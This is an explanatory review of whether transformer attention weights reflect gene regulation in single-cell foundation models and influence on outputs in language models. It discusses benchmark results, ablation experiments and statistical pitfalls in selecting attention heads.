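Most cells have the same genes but differ in which ones are active. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off, and a gene regulatory network records which factor controls which genes. Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* calls co-expression a "deeply insufficient proxy" for regulation, because both genes may respond to a third or be active in the same type of cell.

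Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Each gene is a token, and the model learns to predict hidden genes, or their activity, from the others. Researchers often use the attention weight between two genes as evidence that one regulates the other. The review *Single-cell foundation models* presents this as a normal way to build a gene network.

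Kendiukhov's *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026) tested the practice on two models, scGPT and Geneformer, in 37 analyses comprising 153 statistical tests. Kendiukhov's earlier preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), lists them all. It classifies 95 of the tests as confirmatory, and 63 of these stayed significant after correction for the false discovery rate.

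These totals provide little information about attention. "Confirmatory" here means only that a test has an explicit p-value, though the word usually means that the hypothesis was fixed in advance. The 95 tests also cover very different questions, such as whether correlations between genes are similar in humans and mice. The most important result, on whether attention adds anything to simpler predictors, is among the other 58 entries because Kendiukhov reports it as a confidence interval without a p-value.

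### Predicting which genes respond

The main experiments used CRISPR interference to silence one gene at a time. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to it in untreated cells, then checked whether the top-ranked genes were the ones whose activity changed in the experiment.

The AUROC summarises the quality of such a ranking. It is the area under the curve produced by moving a threshold down the list and plotting the share of responding genes above it against the share of other genes above it. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It equals the probability of superiority, so one can also calculate it by counting pairs. For example, if two responding genes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three others have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the responding gene has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

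For comparison, Kendiukhov ranked genes by their correlation with the silenced gene, the variance of their activity, their average activity, or their dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the measurement fails to detect the gene. The table shows Geneformer's results in K562 cells (a leukaemia line) and RPE1 cells (from the retina).

| Predictor | AUROC, K562 | AUROC, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
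| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Average activity | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| Dropout rate | 0.809 | 0.797 |
| The three statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change after adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change after adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

In K562 cells, attention and correlation performed practically equally (p = 0.73 over 280 silenced genes). The attention weights came from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand using brain data. In RPE1 cells, attention from layer 15 clearly outperformed correlation (d = 0.47, p < 10⁻¹⁰). This d is the average difference in AUROC, 0.09, divided by the standard deviation of the differences, about 0.19. If the differences follow a bell curve, attention gave the better ranking for about 68% of the silenced genes. In a smaller experiment that activated genes instead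 of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation (AUROC 0.55 against 0.65).

The third row makes it hard to believe that attention revealed something about gene regulation in RPE1, as the first two rows alone could easily suggest. A gene's variance doesn't depend on which gene the experimenter silenced, so it gives the same ranking every time, yet that ranking was much better than attention in both cell types. Kendiukhov attributes this to experiments detecting changes more easily in some genes than in others, whatever caused the changes.

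### The test of added value

A predictor that is worse than variance could still contain something that variance lacks. Kendiukhov tested this in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a gene's three statistics whether it will respond, using some of the silenced genes.
2. Measure its AUROC on the remaining silenced genes.
3. Add the attention score to the regression, repeat the procedure, and compare the two AUROCs.

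In K562 cells, the AUROC changed by −0.0004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0. In RPE1 cells, it rose by 0.0001 with an interval that excludes zero, but an improvement this small has no practical value.

A simplified example shows how attention can beat chance and still add nothing to a simpler predictor. Suppose half of all genes have high variance, and 10% of these respond to a given experiment, compared with 1% of the low-variance genes. Attention is high for 80% of the high-variance genes and 20% of the others, whether or not they respond. Then 8.2% of the genes with high attention respond (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%), nearly three times the 2.8% of those with low attention. Within each variance group, however, genes with high and low attention respond at the same rate, so attention adds no information once the variance is known. A shuffled-weight null model would not reveal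 this, because shuffling also breaks the link between attention and variance.

The result held when Kendiukhov tested the regression on genes left out of its training data, and when a more flexible model replaced it. The largest gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.009. The K562 test covers 559,720 combinations of a silenced gene and a possible target, which Kendiukhov says gives it ample power to detect a gain of 0.005. The combinations are not independent, because each silenced gene is paired with the same 1,999 targets, but the narrow confidence interval, computed by resampling whole experiments, supports the same conclusion.

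Another analysis matched each responding gene with five others of similar variance, average activity and dropout rate. The AUROC of attention fell to 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells, still above the chance level of 0.5, but attention again added nothing to the regression. Some signal specific to the gene pair may remain, or the matching may have been imperfect.

The published version also has a positive control, which the preprint lacked. In simulated data with a planted regulatory network, pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the procedure can detect regulation. But Kendiukhov had made the variance uninformative in these data, which left plenty of room for improvement, so the control does not show that the procedure would detect a weak signal on top of a baseline of 0.895.

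For this task, the evaluation shows that a gene's attention score carries information about whether the gene will respond, but three simple statistics of the gene already provide that information.

### Known pairs of regulators and targets

Kendiukhov also asked whether attention recovers pairs listed in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets. In K562 cells, attention in layer 15 did better than correlation, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.649, though layer 15 was the best of 18 layers and only 175 known pairs were available. When Kendiukhov controlled for the co-expression of each pair, 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST remained.

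When Kendiukhov removed the part of the layer 13 attention scores that expression statistics could predict, the scores' AUROC for TRRUST pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while that of correlation hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's title, which describes attention as capturing co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". The preprint already includes a note that single-gene statistics are the main confounder, and the published title is limited to the claim that attention adds no value for predicting perturbation targets.

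The finding also varies between cell types. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, the average AUROC was 0.654, and all nine were above 0.5. For 54 factors in RPE1 cells, the average was 0.559, with a standard deviation of 0.250. This gives a standard error of 0.250/√54 = 0.034, so the average is only 1.7 standard errors above chance.

### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

To test for causal importance, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recover TRRUST pairs and switched off the best ones. Without the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads, the AUROC for responding genes stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. In the blog post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov writes that the paper's most striking finding is that regulatory heads are the most dispensable.

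The experiment supports much less than that. Switching off 50 random heads had no significant effect (p = 0.35), so the drop with 20 may only reflect which heads were in that set. More importantly, this AUROC measures how well attention weights rank the genes, not the model's own predictions. The baseline of 0.704 for layer 13 stayed exactly the same when Kendiukhov switched off all the heads of layer 14 or the feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 15. If the score came from the attention in layer 13, later changes in the network could not have affected it.

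In one check, disrupting the top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov uses this result to show that the intervention worked. It also suggests that the model's predictions depend more on the top-ranked heads than on random ones, though not necessarily because those heads carry regulatory information.

### Networks that researchers still read from attention

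Other researchers still derive gene networks from attention. *Central Dogma Transformer II* ranks 2,361 genes by the attention they receive from the gene *GFI1B*, and separately by the size of their response in an experiment. The two top-100 lists share 28 genes, which is 6.6 times the 4.2 expected by chance (100 × 100 / 2,361), with p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper concludes that attention recovers known regulatory relationships.

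This is convincing evidence against chance, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. The top-ranked genes include regulators of cell division such as *CDC20*, whose activity differs greatly between dividing and resting cells. A useful check would be to count how many of the 100 most variable genes are among the 100 with the strongest responses. If that count were also about 28, the attention weights would have contributed little.

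*PanFoMa* (2025) relies on a visual comparison. Its network for the MHC class II genes, a group of immune genes, has stronger links than scGPT's and one more relevant gene. These genes are typically active together in the same immune cells, so a table of correlations would probably link most of them too. The benchmark for *scPRINT*, a model designed to infer gene networks, is more demanding because it includes GENIE3, an older method that predicts each gene's activity from the others with a random forest. The scPRINT paper also acknowledges that gene activity alone cannot show what kind of interaction a link represents.

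Kendiukhov's own distinction between regulation and response provides the best defence of attention networks. A transcription factor may control a gene whose activity barely changes when the factor disappears, because the cell compensates. Another gene may respond strongly through a long chain of intermediate steps. A network could therefore describe regulation correctly and still be useless for predicting responses. Kendiukhov accepts attention as a source of hypotheses for laboratory tests, and recommends calculating it separately within groups of similar cells. He reports that this method improved the recovery of known pairs by a factor of up to 1.85. With real Geneformer attention, however, the AUROC rose by at most 0.060, and not at all in the best layer.

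Another possibility is that the models have learned little about regulation. Kendiukhov's blog post cites a comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, in which none of five foundation models predicted the effects of perturbations better than simple linear baselines. Studies of other internal features disagree. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a largely negative finding, while *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports regulatory information in the vectors that pass between layers.

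## Predicting influence from attention in large language models

Thorstenson averaged a few attention heads, selected with the help of ten known structures, to find protein contacts. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply a similar idea to text written by large language models. They measure how removing parts of the input affects the output in many example texts, then learn how much each head helps to predict these effects.

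### One coefficient for each head

Suppose a user wants to know which sentences in a long document influenced a model's answer to a question about it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call each sentence in the document a source. A source can also be a single token, or a step in the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. A source is influential if removing it makes the model much less likely to generate the same answer.

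Their method, AT2, gives each source s the score

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is head h's total attention weight on the tokens of the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is a coefficient learned for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the score is simply averaged attention.

For example, suppose a document has three sentences. Head A gives them attention weights of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, and head B gives them 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70. The average weights are 0.325, 0.10 and 0.375, so the third sentence looks most important. But if only head A predicts the effect of removing a sentence, training might give head A a coefficient of 5 and head B a coefficient of 0. The scores are then 3.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first sentence ranks highest.

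To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model 32 times on each, blocking attention to a random half or so of the tokens each time and recording the probability of the original answer. They converted these probabilities to log-odds, then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the log-odds and the summed scores of the remaining tokens. Training started from equal coefficients, so any advantage over averaged attention comes from what the method learned about the heads.

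### Cost and accuracy

They evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-k drop is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The experimenter repeatedly removes a random set of sources and adds up the scores of those that remain, then calculates Spearman's correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer.

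Suppose the answer in the example has a probability of 0.90 with the full document, and four removals give these results:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Sum of learned scores | Sum of averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 3.50 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.475 |

The LDS is 0.8 for the learned scores and −0.4 for averaged attention. The learned score is highest for the first sentence, which gives a top-1 drop of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Averaged attention is highest for the third sentence, which gives a drop of ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12.

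Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three language models of moderate size on 400 new examples from each dataset. The tasks included summarising news, answering questions about documents, and tracing a final answer back to the model's written reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and input gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer using up to 256 removals, which takes much more computation.

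Averaged attention predicted influence especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model correctly answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards and listed all three distances. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the document, but a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest when all heads were averaged.

Training AT2 took about 64,000 forward passes, or runs of the model on a text. Scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of one forward pass, even including the time to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate model to each answer took at least 32 passes per answer to reach similar quality, so AT2 requires less computation in total after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the specific task, so AT2 can be trained once and used for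 many tasks.

A further experiment judged the scores by the correctness of the model's answers rather than by the effect of removal. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, two of which are needed to answer it, while the rest are distractors. For 4,000 questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the passages with low scores and had the model answer again. Deleting passages by AT2 scores improved the answers more than deleting them by averaged attention or by scores from 32 removals per question.

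These results explain part of the dispute about raw attention. The weights do contain information about influence, but averaging them mixes heads that predict it with heads that do not. Using one fixed layer would not solve this, because the heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly through the other two models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found earlier that averaged attention was accurate for some language models and very inaccurate for others, and someone who sees only the attention map can't tell which kind of model produced it.

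A head can have a large coefficient without causing the effect, because its attention may merely coincide with information that other heads pass on. Testing whether the head itself causes the effect would require switching it off.

### Training on human judgments

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a model to interpret attention weights, but uses human judgments as ground truth. For each token, the method, ExpNet, takes the attention weights to and from the classification token in the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A network with 417 parameters turns these 24 weights into a probability that a person would mark the token as a reason for the label.

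Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were classifying sentiment (SST-2), finding ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). People marked the relevant words in all the test sets, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the training labels for SST-2 and CoLA. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the human marks.

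| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On CoLA, random selection beat all 12 existing methods. These methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text, 15 for CoLA, while the number ExpNet marked could vary. This probably accounts for some of ExpNet's advantage. On AUROC, which requires no cutoff, some gradient methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

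Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard than removal, but it measures plausibility rather than influence. On HateXplain, ExpNet best matched the words people marked, with a score of 0.503, when it used only the attention from each word to the classification token. In the last layer, these weights affect only the words' final vectors, which BERT's classifier discards, so they cannot have influenced the prediction.

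### Shapley values and concept vectors

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) combines attention with two established kinds of explanation. The first uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the words according to how much each word adds, on average, to every possible set of other words. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every set. Eggen and colleagues instead estimate the value of a set from attention weights multiplied by their positive gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

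The ground truth was the change in BERT's output after masking words. The table shows comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the highest-scoring words.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
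| SHAP, from repeated masking | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone predicted influence better than chance, and multiplying it by the gradient brought it close to SHAP. On IMDb, the product did better than SHAP in this test but worse when the experimenters kept only the highest-scoring words and masked the rest.

The Shapley calculation contributed nothing to the version in the third row. That version values a set as the sum of its words' scores, so a word adds the same amount to any set it joins, and its Shapley value is just its own score times a constant, as Eggen and colleagues point out. The good result is therefore further evidence for attention multiplied by its gradient, which had also done well in the faithfulness violation test.

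The second method measures how a concept, such as stripes, affects a network's output for a class, such as zebras. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal vectors for striped images from those for other images, and the direction of separation is the concept vector. The score for a class is the share of its images for which a small step in this direction would raise the class's output. Eggen and colleagues weight the effect at each image patch by the attention it receives from the classification token.

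This method has no ground truth. Its scores differed from those of the original method without attention, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that neither is definitive. They tested each score for significance by training 50 concept vectors with different random sets of contrasting images. A small p-value shows that the score does not depend much on the choice of these images, not that the model uses the concept.

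### A corrected attention matrix

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that attention plays a causal role once one removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. Their "efficient attention" modifies the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues so that the corrected weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that the weights are never negative, which would make them a probability distribution.

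A small example contradicts this claim. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Subtracting the weights' projection onto this direction gives corrected weights of about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. They sum to 1 and give the same output of 0.15, but one is negative.

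Naim and Asher ran their experiments on networks with a single attention layer, using the model's own predictions as ground truth. Replacing the original weights with the corrected ones left predictions almost unchanged, as it must by construction. To show that different corrected weights lead to different predictions, they replaced each weight α with 1 − α and applied the correction again. This changed the predictions by 0.06 to 0.18 in Wasserstein distance.

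This is weak evidence for a causal role. In a 179-word review, weights of 1 − α sum to 178, so without rescaling, the intervention also makes the weighted sum much larger than any that occurred in training. Different corrected weights guarantee a different output from the attention layer, but later layers can still map both outputs to the same prediction.

### Choosing among many heads and thresholds

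With hundreds of heads, some will seem to predict influence by chance. Suppose an experimenter correlates the weights of 192 uninformative heads with the effects of removal in 30 texts. If the heads are independent, the largest absolute correlation will average about 0.5. On new texts, the same head's expected correlation is 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this error by evaluating the coefficients on examples they did not use for training. Studies that name individual heads need a similar safeguard.

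In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) selected four heads from the 192 in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model whose parameters stayed frozen. Bektursun measured how strongly each head attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. Bektursun also trained a small interface around the frozen layers for tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits or adding binary numbers, and switched off one head at a time to find which heads mattered most for each task.

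Four of the most important heads were also among the 38 with the highest word-matching scores. If someone picks four of 192 heads at random, the probability that all four are in the top 38 is

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013

Bektursun set the cutoff in advance, but also calculated how much weaker the result would be if an analyst had been free to choose the cutoff or to choose among three attention patterns. To do this, Bektursun shuffled the attention scores among the heads 10,000 times and applied the most favourable choice to each shuffle.

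| Choices allowed | p |
|---|---|
| None: word matching, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three attention patterns | 0.0013 |
| Best of three cutoffs (30, 38 or 50 heads) | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

The last p-value is ten times the first, and a rough calculation supports it. The probability that four random heads are all in the top 50 is 0.0042, so the probability of this happening at least once in three tries is about 0.013. By the same reasoning, the p-value in the second row should be about 0.004, unless the three patterns select nearly the same heads.

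These corrections still don't account for the choice to count only four heads. A fifth head also ranked first or second in the removal tests, but it ranked only 114th in word matching. Bektursun reports that the probability of at least four of the five being in the top 38 by chance is 0.006. If the analyst can also choose among three cutoffs and three patterns, the p-value could be as high as about 0.05.

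The shuffles also treat heads in different layers as interchangeable. All four selected heads are in layers 26 and 27, so the result might reflect a difference between layers. Shuffling scores only within each layer would test this. In a robot-control task that used layer 26 alone, heads with higher word-matching scores tended to matter less, contrary to expectation (correlation magnitude 0.37, p = 0.039).

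Switching off one of the four heads did reduce the success rate in that task, from 63% to 10%, while switching off a control head reduced it to 47%. Switching off three of the other 31 heads in the layer, one at a time, caused larger drops. The selected head mattered more than the control in each of five training runs, though by a smaller factor on average. Bektursun therefore claims only that word-matching heads are more common among the important heads, and that this one head affects the task.

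### Repeating the whole selection

When the selection has several steps, listing every choice becomes impractical. Researchers can instead build a null model by repeating the complete procedure on data without the effect. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this for Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 heads. They gave the model prompts containing 200 letters, either 50 or 150 of them B and the rest C, and asked it to choose between two unrelated words. The number of Bs shifted the model's preference, although neither word was correct.

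Li and colleagues searched for up to 12 heads responsible for this shift. They ranked all the heads, kept 192, narrowed them to 48 by intervening on each individually, then added heads one at a time. In each of 99 null trials, they randomly swapped the labels "50" and "150" within matched pairs of prompts and repeated the entire search. None matched the original result, so p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 trials can give.

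They could test only one of the four ways of ordering the letters. In the other three, each count produces exactly one sequence, so repeated runs add no independent evidence. They rightly report no p-value for those three.

Even a mediocre set of heads could have passed this test. The statistic cannot exceed the difference in the model's preference between the two labels. Random swaps nearly eliminate this difference, so the statistic had to be small in the null trials, whichever heads the search selected. In the main experiment the difference was about 3.2. With 96 pairs, swapping would typically reduce it to about 0.3, far below the observed statistic of 2.69.

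The comparison with random heads from the same layers is a better test of the selection. Li and colleagues evaluated the sets on separate batches and on counts not used in the search. They also tested eight heads, chosen only with letter prompts, on a task in ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports and had to say whether more of them supported one state than another, such as open or closed. Switching off the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Switching off heads selected directly on the language task lowered it by 15.2 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shared heads may help to produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence, because both tasks required a "yes" or "no".

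### Removal as the standard

A model trained to predict the effects of removal can't explain the language model's decisions better than removal itself does. It also learns how the language model responds to the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates. The top-k drop and the LDS cannot detect this problem because they also rely on removal.

Redundancy causes another difficulty. As Kadem and Zheng point out, the effect of removing one component can depend on which others are present. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Keeping the first then matters only when the second is missing. If every sentence has a 50% chance of removal, a linear model would give each of the two a score of 0.5. With a 10% chance, the score would be only 0.1. The experimenter chooses the removal rate, so the scores AT2 learns to predict depend partly on that choice.

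AT2 has a related limitation. It scores each source separately and adds up the scores, so it cannot represent such interactions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that a model attends to evidence for every likely next word. If "cat" and "dog" are both probable, the attention weights may highlight support for "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

The model may also have learned a fact in training, a case that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) addresses. If a document contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", removing that sentence will hardly lower the probability of "Paris", so it gets a low score even if the model copied the word from it.

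Altering facts would provide a standard for judging attribution methods that does not depend on removing text. An experimenter could change a film's release year in a document from 1985 to 1987 and ask the model for the year. If the model answers 1987 with the altered document but 1985 without any document, the altered sentence is almost certainly the source of the answer, and a good attribution method should give it the highest score. Repeating the altered sentence elsewhere would show how the method handles redundancy.
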